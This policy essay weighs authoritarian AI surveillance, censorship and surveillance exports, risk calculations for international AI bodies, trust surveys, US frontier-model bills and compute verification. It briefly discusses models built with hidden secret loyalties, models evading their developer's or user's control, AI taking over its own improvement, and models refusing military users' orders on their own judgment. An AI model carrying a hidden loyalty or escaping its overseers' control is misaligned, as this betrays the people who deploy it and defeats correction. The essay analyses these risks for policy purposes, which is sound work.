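A state that uses AI to control its population still needs police. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that "seeing is not enforcing", since the people who carry out a crackdown can shirk, defect or disobey. Carrozza and colleagues note that the Chinese Communist Party relies on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, which long predates AI.

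Officials may also resist surveillance of themselves. China has tried an anti-corruption system called Zero Trust, which searched government records for signs that officials were taking money. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported that several local governments had switched it off. A dictator who replaced such officials with AI would have to trust the people who built and maintained it. If Forethought is right that developers could hide secret loyalties in a model, he would still have subordinates who might betray him, and they would be harder to find.

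Surveillance can work even when the technology is poor, because people who believe the government sees everything will censor themselves. According to *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, a University of Georgia summary of their research, Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff" and think activists can weaken it by explaining what the systems miss. That will help only while the systems still miss a lot, and activists who overestimate the gaps could get people arrested.

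### Language models and censorship

Censorship was one of the first tasks that Chinese companies automated. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a system that spans government and private companies and now relies on powerful AI. The government supervises the companies' software as well as its results. Since March 2022, large platforms have had to register algorithms that could influence public opinion or help people mobilise, and update the entries when they change the algorithms. Later rules for generative AI require human review of politically sensitive functions, so people still do some of the censorship work.

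The political scientist Eddie Yang identified a weakness in automated censorship, which he called the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". When people fear punishment, they hide what they think, so their posts give a censorship system less information to learn from. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes his paper's conclusion that AI performs worse as repression increases. Language models may reduce this problem because they learn from text written all over the world, including places where people criticise governments openly. They can also recognise sarcasm and coded language that a list of banned words would miss.

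There is some evidence that people in China are using language models to flag politically sensitive posts. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked collection of 133,000 examples, some from as late as December 2024, for a model meant to do this. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police officers who extorted money from business owners. The leak did not show who had built the system or how well it worked.

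A month earlier, OpenAI said it had banned users who had asked ChatGPT to help fix the code of a surveillance tool. The tool was meant to search Western social media for calls to protest in Western countries about human rights in China. The users claimed to be sending reports to the Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI's investigators thought the tool ran on a version of Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had published for anyone to download.

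These cases show that people have tried to build such systems, but not how much the systems have improved censorship. Research on face recognition has linked police purchases to later protests, but no comparable study of language models exists yet. In the November 2022 demonstrations, people also protested by holding up blank sheets of paper, which left little for a text filter to detect.

Opponents of a government can use AI too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, accepts that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency, but adds that it helps activists organise and expose corruption. Patel doubts that the two effects will cancel out, because he thinks AI amplifies the power people already have, and governments already control the police and the army. He is probably right about countries where the police obey the government. Exposing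 corruption is more useful where courts, voters or rival politicians can act on it.

### Who buys surveillance AI

A government can now buy these systems from abroad instead of developing them itself. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,636 international deals made between 2008 and 2021, most of them found by searching company websites and the news. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Companies in 34 other countries sold the rest, more than two-thirds of the total.

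Democracies bought a lot of this technology too. The table gives the average number of deals for each importing country.

| Seller | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies tend to be richer and to buy more advanced technology of every kind, so researchers compared imports of surveillance AI with imports of other advanced products, such as robots. They found that autocracies and weak democracies were unusually likely to import surveillance AI, especially from China. These countries were also more likely to buy it from China in years of political unrest. The researchers found no such pattern in mature democracies or in imports of other advanced technology.

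The timing suggests that governments bought the systems to deal with unrest, but it does not prove that the systems then made those countries less free. Political institutions got worse around the time of the purchases, but a government dismantling democracy may buy cameras and jail journalists for the same reason. Each announcement also counts equally in the data, whether it is for a small contract or a national network, and secret deals do not appear. American companies might be less willing to publicise sales to dictators, but the comparison between China and other exporters looked much the same when the researchers excluded the United States.

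Carrozza and colleagues think AI may matter most in countries that are still becoming authoritarian. China spent decades building its network of local officials and informants before it added AI. A government without such a network can now buy a ready-made surveillance system under a name like "safe city". Their examples of interested buyers include Myanmar's military government, Sri Lanka, Indonesia and the Philippines. Once a government has connected the system's cameras to a national identity database, later governments will find the system hard to remove and may be tempted to use it.

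*How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* (Dergacheva, 2026) describes the main danger as the ability to suppress any protest. China has not managed that, even with far more money and staff than most of the governments that buy its surveillance technology. But a government trying to win a rigged election might only need to identify a few hundred organisers before they can bring out a crowd.

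### What follows for international rules

Even strong evidence that AI helps repression would justify Amodei's plan to withhold chips from authoritarian states only if withholding them made repression noticeably harder. Chinese police were buying useful face recognition before 2020, and China now exports it. If the price of a given AI capability falls tenfold each year, chip controls that made it ten times as expensive would delay it by only a year. Published models such as Llama are also available for download.

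Chip controls might do more to prevent the kind of repression that Forethought warns about, in which AI replaces officials and soldiers. Running millions of capable agents would take a great deal of compute, so a shortage of chips would limit how many a government could use. Democracies could also stop their own companies from selling surveillance systems to repressive governments. China would probably take some of that business, but a government that wanted the best equipment would have fewer sellers.

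Limits on how states use AI are useful only if someone can detect violations and make the government stop. The evidence gives some reason to hope for this in partly democratic countries. Simmons found that human rights treaties help most in countries like these, and Carrozza and colleagues expect surveillance AI to do the most harm there. The limits would have to be in force before unrest begins, because governments buy these systems when they face unrest and are least likely to accept new restrictions then. Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance from outside, because the same camera can be used to look for a stolen car or a protester.

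The evidence gives limited support to people who fear any new state power over AI, because they need to show that the new power would add to what governments can already do. The Chinese police departments that Beraja and colleagues studied used ordinary purchasing contracts and did not need help from a licensing authority for frontier models. Patel expects free models to be good enough to monitor camera footage by 2028. His estimate is therefore a good argument for laws against mass surveillance but a weak one against safety tests for frontier models, because a government would not need the regulator's cooperation to watch people.

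A new government power would make repression easier if it removed one of the remaining chances to refuse. Patel fears that a regulator might do this by banning models with their own sense of right and wrong. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials will put heavy pressure on a company whose terms restrict them. Forethought says that concentrating frontier development in one government project would leave fewer people able to object, and advises against it unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Supporters of such a project usually want it for safety, so they would have to show that it prevents a greater danger than a coup by the people who run it.

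## Whether distrust of a government carries over to international bodies

No international body took part in the Chinese police's purchases of face recognition or in the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Anyone who cites such cases against an AI treaty has to explain how misuse at home would spread to the treaty or grow because of it.

### The argument in six steps

Spelled out in full, the argument might run like this:

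1. Governments misuse AI and their powers over AI companies.
2. An international body for AI would consist of governments, and national authorities would carry out its rules.
3. A body that consists of governments, or depends on them, is at least as likely to misuse power as they are.
4. International rules would therefore lead to more misuse than there would be without them.
5. The extra misuse would do more harm than the rules prevented.
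6. States should therefore not adopt international rules.

Step 1 is true of some governments at some times, so it is better to say that any government has some chance of turning abusive while a treaty is in force.

Step 2 is largely right, because states create international bodies, fund them and sit on their councils. But their decision-makers do not always take orders from a government, as the judgment against Russia in Glukhin's case showed.

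Step 3 is the weakest because a group can behave better or worse than its members do separately. A government that jails its critics may still vote to stop another country from building a dangerous model, because its leaders could be among the victims. It may also excuse another member's abuses in return for silence about its own. The three large jurisdictions that Risse compares each fall short in a different way, so one might object to what another tolerates, or they might agree only on the weakest protections.

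Step 4 compares a world with the rules to a world without them. With the rules, abusive governments might gain control of the international body. A national authority might misuse powers that the treaty required its government to create, which is the danger closest to Patel's. A government might also cite the treaty as an excuse for repression it already wanted. But membership could reduce misuse if other states used it to restrain a government that turned on its own people.

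Even if misuse increased, step 5 would still require comparing the harm from misuse with the harm that the rules prevent. Evidence of government misuse is not enough to make that comparison, because it concerns only the first harm.

### Five governments and one council

An international body can be less dangerous than its members, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose five states run a body together, and each has a 20% chance of having an abusive government, meaning one that would use the body's powers to punish or spy on people. For now, assume these chances are independent, so one government becoming abusive doesn't make the others more likely to.

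If the body acts whenever three of the five vote in favour, abusive governments control it only when at least three states have one at the same time:

- Exactly three: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12%
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.64%
- All five: 0.2⁵ = 0.03%

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of possible groups of three and four states, respectively. The total is about 6%, less than a third of the risk in any single member. The risk is lower still in larger councils: with 15 independent members, like the council in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the chance of an abusive majority is about 0.4%.

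The voting rule changes the result a great deal.

| Votes needed to act | Chance that abusive governments can act on their own | Chance that they can block action |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 0.03% |
| Two | 26% | 0.7% |
| Three | 6% | 6% |
| Four | 0.7% | 26% |
| Five, so that each state has a veto | 0.03% | 67% |

Giving every state a veto almost rules out abuse by the international body, but it also lets an abusive government stop the body from acting in two cases out of three. A veto would be enough for a government that wanted to hide a dangerous project or protect its security service from criticism. The UN Security Council has this problem because each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

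The safest voting threshold therefore depends on the decision. If the body can have a scientist arrested or a data centre destroyed, a wrongful decision may be worse than inaction, which favours a high threshold. If the vote is only about sending inspectors to a suspicious site, a blocked inspection may be worse than an unnecessary one, which favours a lower threshold. Simple majority voting treats wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act as equally bad.

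These results also assume that each member is more likely to behave well than badly. If each state's chance of an abusive government were 60%, the chance of an abusive majority would be 68%, so the body would be more dangerous than a typical member. Unequal power also affects the risk. If four members always followed the fifth because it supplied their chips, the body would be abusive whenever that one government was, which is 20% of the time.

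### When governments turn abusive together

When one government turns abusive, others are more likely to do so too. A war or a terrorist attack can frighten many governments at once, political movements cross borders, and a new surveillance system may go on sale everywhere in the same year. A powerful country can also press others to copy its policies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes American pressure on allies to loosen their AI rules, and the same kind of pressure could spread worse policies. AI could add a new link. If five governments ran their police on one company's model, all five would be vulnerable if someone had built a secret loyalty into it.

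Suppose the five states go through calm and dangerous periods together. In calm periods, which make up four-fifths of the time, each state has a 10% chance of having an abusive government. In dangerous periods, the chance is 60%. The average is still 20%, but the states are now more likely to have abusive governments at the same time. The table compares this case with independent states and with states that always turn abusive together. "Your government" means the government of any one member, and the body decides by three votes out of five except in the row on vetoes.

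| Situation | Independent | Partly linked | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your government is abusive | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Abusive governments control the body | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| At least one abusive government could use a veto | 67% | 53% | 20% |
| Your government is abusive, but the others can outvote it | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| Your government is not abusive, but the body is | 2% | 4% | 0% |

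If governments always become abusive at the same time, the body is as likely to become abusive as each member, and having many members gives no protection. In the partly linked case, more than half of that protection is already lost. The link matters because a body set up for emergencies would use its strongest powers in dangerous periods, when many governments might be frightened and few voters would object to harsh measures.

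A body with more members therefore doesn't necessarily offer more protection. Fifteen states that depend on one ally, buy the same systems and fear the same enemy may offer less than five with different suppliers, alliances and political histories. A coalition of democracies would probably start with a lower risk of abuse in each state, but its members might be more likely to become abusive together. A body that included rivals would have members that were more independent of one another, but perhaps more of them would be abusive.

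The last two rows show how membership changes the risks for someone living in one of these states. With independent governments, there is a 2% chance that the body is abusive but the person's own government is not, a danger the person would avoid without membership. There is a 16% chance that the person's own government is abusive but the other members could outvote it. On these invented numbers, membership seems to protect the person more than it endangers them, but only if members may vote on what a government does to its own people. A treaty that covers only dangerous models does not allow such votes.

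### Powers at home and ready excuses

Council votes don't change who appoints a country's regulator, so the chance that the regulator answers to an abusive government stays at 20% under every voting rule. On average, one of the five states will have such a regulator. Distrust of a national government therefore carries over fully to any part of a treaty which that government enforces.

The treaty could still change how much power an abusive government has. Suppose only two of the five states would have licensed frontier models without the treaty. On average, 0.4 abusive governments would then hold licensing powers, compared with 1 if the treaty requires all five states to license models. The difference of 0.6 probably overstates the treaty's effect, because an abusive government might have introduced licensing anyway. It also does not count any catastrophe that licensing prevented.

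A government can use a treaty as an excuse, as many did with Resolution 1373, even when the other four are honest and the body works as its founders intended. Suppose a treaty told states to find people who use AI to design viruses. A health ministry might demand the chat logs of everyone who had asked a model about a particular disease, including a journalist investigating a hospital outbreak. It could tell foreign critics, some of whom would have been demanding stricter enforcement, that it was only enforcing the agreement.

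Such an excuse is more useful to a government that still has to win elections and court cases than to a secure dictatorship, which can take the logs without one. Simmons found that human rights treaties help most in partly democratic countries, so the places where a treaty protects people most may also be where it is most useful as an excuse.

### When other states can help

To outvote an abusive government, the other members have to learn what it is doing, have the authority to object, and care enough to accept the consequences of objecting. The example leaves out the last condition. A government may dislike a neighbour's treatment of dissidents and still say nothing because it wants gas or soldiers from that neighbour.

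Foreign governments will also help some victims much more readily than others. If China's regulator failed an American model that had passed the same tests in four other countries, the American government would have a commercial reason to complain and good evidence. A Chinese start-up whose founder had criticised the Communist Party would have no foreign government to complain on its behalf and probably no foreign test results. International supervision is likely to protect foreign companies better than it protects a country's own citizens, unless those citizens can complain themselves.

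### An experiment on national and international rules

The public does not seem to reason in the six steps set out above. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or technological innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people chose a proposal.

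Aiming at safety instead of innovation had the largest effect, making a proposal 12.5 percentage points more likely to win. Making it international instead of national added 2.9 points, as did giving the task to government authorities instead of firms. The table shows how these effects varied between countries, in percentage points. An asterisk marks an effect too small to tell apart from chance.

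| Country | International instead of national rules | Government authorities instead of firms |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +7.0 | −3.0* |
| India | +5.4 | +1.6* |
| Brazil | +4.6 | −2.6 |
| Germany | +4.2 | +5.7 |
| United Kingdom | +3.4 | +5.2 |
| United States | +0.4* | +2.8 |
| China | −4.0 | +10.5 |

China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to any agreement, were the only surveyed countries where respondents did not prefer international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents favoured national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. This does not mean they opposed a treaty, since respondents were comparing two proposals. On average, people in the seven countries rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale.

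Policing is the subject closest to government misuse, and the survey's introduction to it mentioned concerns about over-policing and privacy as well as possible benefits. People still preferred government authorities to firms, by 4.6 points. They preferred international rules by only 1.6 points, compared with 5.0 points for warfare. If the introduction raised fears of police abuse, those fears did not lead many people to favor international rules. However, the proposals described only rules that many countries had agreed on, with no outside court or inspectors.

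Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people with more and less trust in institutions, though they had not planned this analysis in advance. People who trusted their national government more had a stronger preference for government authorities over firms. People who trusted the UN more had a slightly stronger preference for international rules. Trust in government did not significantly predict whether people thought AI needed regulation at all.

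The survey's most relevant result for the argument from distrust is that people's trust in their own government was almost unrelated to how far they thought their country should work with others on global problems, even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Distrustful people were therefore about as willing to see their country cooperate as trusting ones. The figure pools all seven countries, though, so it could hide opposite patterns in different countries.

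Political scientists have repeatedly found that people who distrust their national institutions also tend to distrust bodies such as the UN and the EU. Some people may judge distant bodies by the government they know, and others may be less trusting of everyone. In the seven-country survey, people who distrusted their government also tended to distrust technology companies (a correlation of 0.44), so they are not especially likely to want companies left in charge. A person can think poorly of the UN and still want countries to agree on rules, perhaps because no single country can deal with the problem.

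Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, give another reason not to treat trust as one general attitude. They analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to the World Values Survey, which asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Of those who chose one or the other, 57% said good. The best predictor of that answer was a belief that science and technology improve the world.

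Confidence in institutions was not so consistently linked to views of AI. In some of the social groups that Flanders and Nungsari identified, people who saw institutions as competent and honest viewed AI more favourably, but in others there was no clear link. In their main prediction model, having more confidence in government than one's compatriots could even predict an unfavourable view of AI. The researchers suggest that some people welcome AI because they trust institutions to control it, while others hope it will replace officials they distrust. They cannot test this with their data, and the differences between groups depended on how they sorted people. The question was also about AI itself, so the answers give no direct evidence on whether people want international rules.

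### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. IT-Online gives the samples as 28,333 adults in 24 countries and two American surveys of 3,605 and 5,023 people. The table takes the results on people's own countries from *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) and the rest from *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025). The figures are medians across countries.

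| Regulator | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The EU is the closest thing to an international regulator in the survey, and people trusted it to regulate AI almost as much as they trusted their own countries. Outside its member states, a median of 48% trusted it. Greece is the clearest example of distrust at home that does not carry over to the EU. Only 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI, the lowest such share in the survey, but about four in ten trusted the EU. Americans trusted the EU about as much as their own country (43% and 44%). Only 13% of Americans trusted China, so an American government would find it very hard to win voters' support for a treaty that relied on Chinese promises without a way to check them.

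Trust also depends on who is in office. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party had more trust in their country as a regulator. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted it to regulate AI, counting people who lean towards each party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Democrats doubted the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans did. As the title indicates, Republicans had previously been the more doubtful party. A regulator that keeps its powers for 20 years will probably serve under some presidents whom Democrats distrust and others whom Republicans distrust.

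Some of the 2025 figures may already be out of date. Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) finds that views of the United States have worsened in many of the 36 countries it covers, amid growing concern about US foreign policy and the health of US democracy. The wording of survey questions also matters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI "responsibly", the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore was highest at 81%. Some Americans may expect their government to regulate effectively but not responsibly, though the two surveys also differed in other ways.

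Fagan and Armeli (2026), in *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably*, report on interviews with 45,658 people between February and May 2026. A median of 55% viewed the UN favourably and 37% unfavourably. Opinion had worsened in ten countries since Pew last asked, and in Nigeria the favourable share fell from 80% to 63% within a year. In the United States, 76% of liberals viewed the UN favourably, compared with 35% of conservatives. Confidence in a national government does not always extend to international bodies. About two-thirds or more of Israelis trusted their country to regulate AI in 2025, but only 18% viewed the UN favourably in 2026. The UN question did not mention AI, so answers may reflect views on other matters, such as peacekeeping or the UN's resolutions on Gaza.

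### Trust and good behaviour

High public trust in these surveys does not show that a regulator is unlikely to abuse its powers. In India, 89% of people trusted their country to regulate AI, four times the share in Greece, yet Lundgren and Tallberg, using a standard classification of political systems, list India as an electoral autocracy. They list China as a closed autocracy, and people there may prefer national rules because they are satisfied with their government, because they have heard little criticism of it, or because they are careful about what they tell a survey company.

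Pew asked about regulating "effectively", but a regulator can be effective at the wrong things, such as censoring every critical post within a minute. Low trust is just as ambiguous, since a person may distrust the EU for rules that seem too weak, too strict or too slow.

Public trust still affects whether a treaty can last. A government will find it easier to leave an unpopular body, and people who distrust a regulator may be less willing to report violations to it. But citizens who trust a regulator highly may not notice when it starts to favour the ruling party's friends.

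People can better judge whether to trust an institution by what it does when its member governments want it to act differently. By that test, the European Court of Human Rights has earned more trust than the Counter-Terrorism Committee. No agency for frontier models exists yet, so people judging a proposed one can look only at its rules, its members and the record of similar bodies.

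## Whether rules can be written so that abuse is hard

A law on frontier models can go wrong in two opposite ways. Officials may use it to punish a company whose models are safe, or they may let a dangerous model through because its owner is an ally or because the country wants to win the AI race. Many safeguards against one of these failures do little about the other, and some make it worse.

American companies already face something close to licensing. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for frontier models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) described the administration's approach as licensing in all but name. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which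 models it covered or who was allowed to read it. A company can hardly prove that an official broke a rule it has never seen, so even a mediocre statute might make abuse harder than it is now.

### Powers limited to named risks

The plan Amodei published in June would let the government block a model only over four named dangers, so an official who disliked a chatbot's answers about the president would have no lawful reason to block it. Amodei doesn't describe how the plan's protection against favouritism would work.

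The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The list doesn't include "mass persuasion", which Patel feared a regulator would punish.

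A hostile official could still exploit this definition. If a model refused an order from a military user, the official might describe the refusal as evading a user's control and argue that it would get soldiers killed. A judge might well reject that argument, but the company would first have to get to court.

The bill's test for an acceptable model leaves more to judgement. The model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $2 billion in benefits and its worst plausible accident would cost $500 billion. If a tester puts the chance of that accident at one in 1,000, the expected loss is $500 million and the model passes. At one in 100, the expected loss is $5 billion and it fails. Testing is still so immature that two honest experts could easily differ by that much, so an official who could choose the expert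 could often determine whether the model passes.

Broader wording would make abuse easier. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm". Nearly every frontier model might qualify, because "capable of" does not require the harm to be likely.

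A narrow list can also omit a danger nobody has foreseen. Amodei writes that when Anthropic gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that matter little can take up 95% of the effort while the list leaves out some of the biggest risks. Congress could let officials add new risks, but then the list would no longer limit those officials much. Congress could instead make the additions itself, but that may take years. Amodei expects AI may eventually need stricter rules than the ones he proposes, so the list would probably grow.

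The July bill also limits which companies officials can bring under it. They may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them, so they could not extend the rules to a small company that had annoyed the president. They could, however, exempt a friendly company by raising the revenue threshold to just above its revenue. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, which would give others time to object.

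### Who tests the models

It is harder for an official to get a false test result if someone else does the testing. Amodei would accept testing by either a government agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. In Congress, the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

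Under the July version of FRONTIER, a testing organisation would need a licence from a new under secretary for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary. The organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, but the listed conditions do not mention independence from the government. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the organisation had approved proved inadequately safe, unless the organisation had warned the developer and been ignored. The listed grounds for revocation do not include rejecting a safe model, so a cautious tester would have reason to reject too many. The UN's Counter-Terrorism Committee created a similar incentive for governments.

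The under secretary would also have to revoke a licence if technology had made the tester's methods obsolete. Models change every few months, so an official could probably say this about any tester whose results they disliked. Expert panels would advise on licences, but the under secretary would still decide.

Supporters of private testing hope that competition will keep standards high. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that backed the bill, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But companies might choose the most lenient tester. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities later failed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories.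 A private tester would therefore have few possible customers and a strong incentive to keep each one. The paper suggests that government-run testing could be faster and more independent.

Random assignment of testers would prevent both companies and officials from choosing one that suits them. As another useful safeguard, the July bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive some of the reports. A Democratic attorney general might notice that a Republican administration had ignored an alarming audit. This safeguard would do less for a company whose safe model the federal government had blocked, because a state cannot permit what a federal order forbids.

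Outside testing also gives more people access to a company's files. An industry representative quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* warned that an earlier draft's audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets and private records at risk. Government evaluators working inside a company might also see users' conversations, so the law would have to forbid them from sharing these with the police.

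### Three bills in Congress

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, by withholding approval | The commerce secretary |
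| Grounds | Danger, with no binding federal safety standards | A model needs approval before release | Unacceptable danger, judged against government standards |
| Appeal | Ordinary court review by default | Ordinary court review by default | The same, plus a promise of "due process" |

The comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions no special route for appeals. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process under SAFE but doesn't explain what a company could do about an unfair order. However, American law already generally lets a company ask a court to overturn an agency's final decision as arbitrary or unlawful, unless Congress has ruled that out.

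An appeal is harder when officials have not decided anything. Under MONITOR, a regulator could keep a model off the market simply by not answering. To do the same under FRONTIER, the government would have to issue an order, which the company could challenge. But a regulator could then favour a company by ignoring a bad test result. A deadline would help prevent delay under MONITOR, but if missing it meant automatic approval, an understaffed regulator would end up approving models that nobody had checked.

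SAFE gives officials the most power. Besides setting the standards, the government could require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Such limits address the danger of AI taking over its own improvement, which a test of a finished model may catch too late. But the requirement would also let an official accept a loose limit from one company and demand a tight one from its rival. A law could reduce this risk by applying the same limit to every company above a given size.

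Most of SAFE would not take effect for 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes these as targeted powers for a "serious and immediate danger". For more than a year, the secretary could therefore halt a model before the standards for judging it applied. Congress might accept that because a danger could arise before the standards take effect, but it could at least require a judge to confirm each order within days.

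Some of the pressure for strong federal powers comes from people who mainly distrust companies. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad group of other organisations asked the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. They also asked for independent audits and for stronger state laws to stay in force. Their minimum demands did not include protection against a regulator that misused its powers. Schiff (2026) was also worried about companies that regulate themselves. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, three months before introducing MONITOR, he called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

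### Court orders and expiry dates

Protection before a final ruling matters a great deal. Anthropic won quick relief from one court but waited months for a decision from the other. A law could make quick relief automatic by having every emergency order lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge found evidence of a named risk. It would also have to stop officials from reissuing an order on the same evidence.

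This would protect a company from months of delay, but judges would sometimes get it wrong. They usually know little about model testing and tend to defer to the government on national security. If a judge wrongly let a company publish a model's weights, nobody could recall the copies. One compromise would be to require less proof from the government when it wants to delay a release that cannot be reversed, and more when it wants to withdraw a product people already use.

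Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a power. The Patriot Act provision that the government used to justify collecting Americans' phone records had one. Congress extended it in 2010 and 2011, when few people knew about the collection, and ended the programme only when the provision came up again after Snowden's disclosures. An expiry date therefore works much better if legislators know how officials have used the power. An AI regulator could publish how long it made each company wait and why it blocked any model, leaving out only details that would help someone build a weapon.

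### Limits on the government's own use of AI

Even a perfectly fair licensing system would not stop a police force from using AI to track protesters. The July version of FRONTIER excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion makes sense in that a regulator in the Commerce Department is a poor judge of military operations, but it means that other laws have to restrain the government.

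The simplest place to start is probably the data-broker loophole, which lets government agencies buy personal data without a warrant. A law could ban them from buying any data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The US House of Representatives passed a bill like this in 2024, but the Senate did not.

Such a ban would block cheap access to information about people whom no judge has found reason to suspect, but it would not cover the government's own tax files, immigration records and cameras. An agency might also pay a private company to analyse the data and hand over only a list of names, so the law would have to cover conclusions as well as raw data. Because people rarely learn that an agency has bought their data, an independent reviewer would need access to the agency's contracts and search records.

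Beyond a ban on using autonomous weapons at home, Amodei wants those used abroad, and the systems that coordinate them, to respond to court orders and legislation instead of blindly following commands. A legal panel or the courts might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate oversight. This would restore some of the protection that soldiers provide when they refuse orders. But an enemy could try to steal the switch, and a president could fill the panel with loyalists.

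The proposed right to AI as capable as the government's would help people who know the government is acting against them. For example, a company ordered to block its model could use such an AI to find errors in the evidence behind the order. The right would be little use to someone an agency was watching in secret.

### Measuring compute without reading the work

A treaty that limits training needs a way to check how much training is going on. Inspectors can learn a good deal from the number of chips and how long they run. If 100,000 H100 chips each perform about 400 trillion useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the July FRONTIER text, in about 29 days. Inspectors who knew that a data centre had only 10,000 such chips could be sure, without reading any files, that it would need more than nine months to reach the threshold.

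They could often also tell what kind of work the chips were doing, because training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. This sign is becoming less reliable, because much of today's training consists of a model generating answers and learning from the good ones, which can look a lot like serving customers.

A stronger method would have chips record a fingerprint of the model's weights at random moments. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any weight changes but does not reveal the weights. Inspectors would later pick a stretch of training between two fingerprints and ask the company to repeat it inside a sealed computer. If the repeat ended with the same fingerprint, the company's record of that stretch would be accurate. Small rounding differences between chips make exact matches harder.

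Inspectors would check only a sample. Suppose a company disguised forbidden work that took up 2% of its declared training. If inspectors reran 20 random stretches of the training, the chance of catching at least one false record would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With 100 stretches, it would be 87%. But more checks would cost more, and each mismatch would give inspectors a reason to open files that the system was meant to keep private. The calculation leaves out chips that the company never declared.

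Verification that checks compute but not content would make it hard for an inspector to steal trade secrets or read users' conversations, but inspectors would miss violations that show up only in the content. A model designed to help make viruses might use as much compute as one that translates novels. A company could also train several models below the compute threshold and combine them later, or find a method that needs much less compute.

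AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* favours a more intrusive approach. Inspectors would work alongside a company's employees, question them and examine the hardware. They might also direct AI agents to search large amounts of company data for possible violations. This would make a training run much harder to hide. But the agents could search a company's messages for criticism of the government as quickly as for forbidden research.

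Negotiators could limit the agents to a published list of searches and require a record of those searches that several parties could read. The agents might report only that they had found a possible violation, and inspectors would then need permission to see the file. This would be slower than free access, and companies might avoid the words on the list. Where a hidden run could cause a catastrophe, governments may decide to accept the intrusion, but they would need much stronger rules about what inspectors could do with anything else they found.

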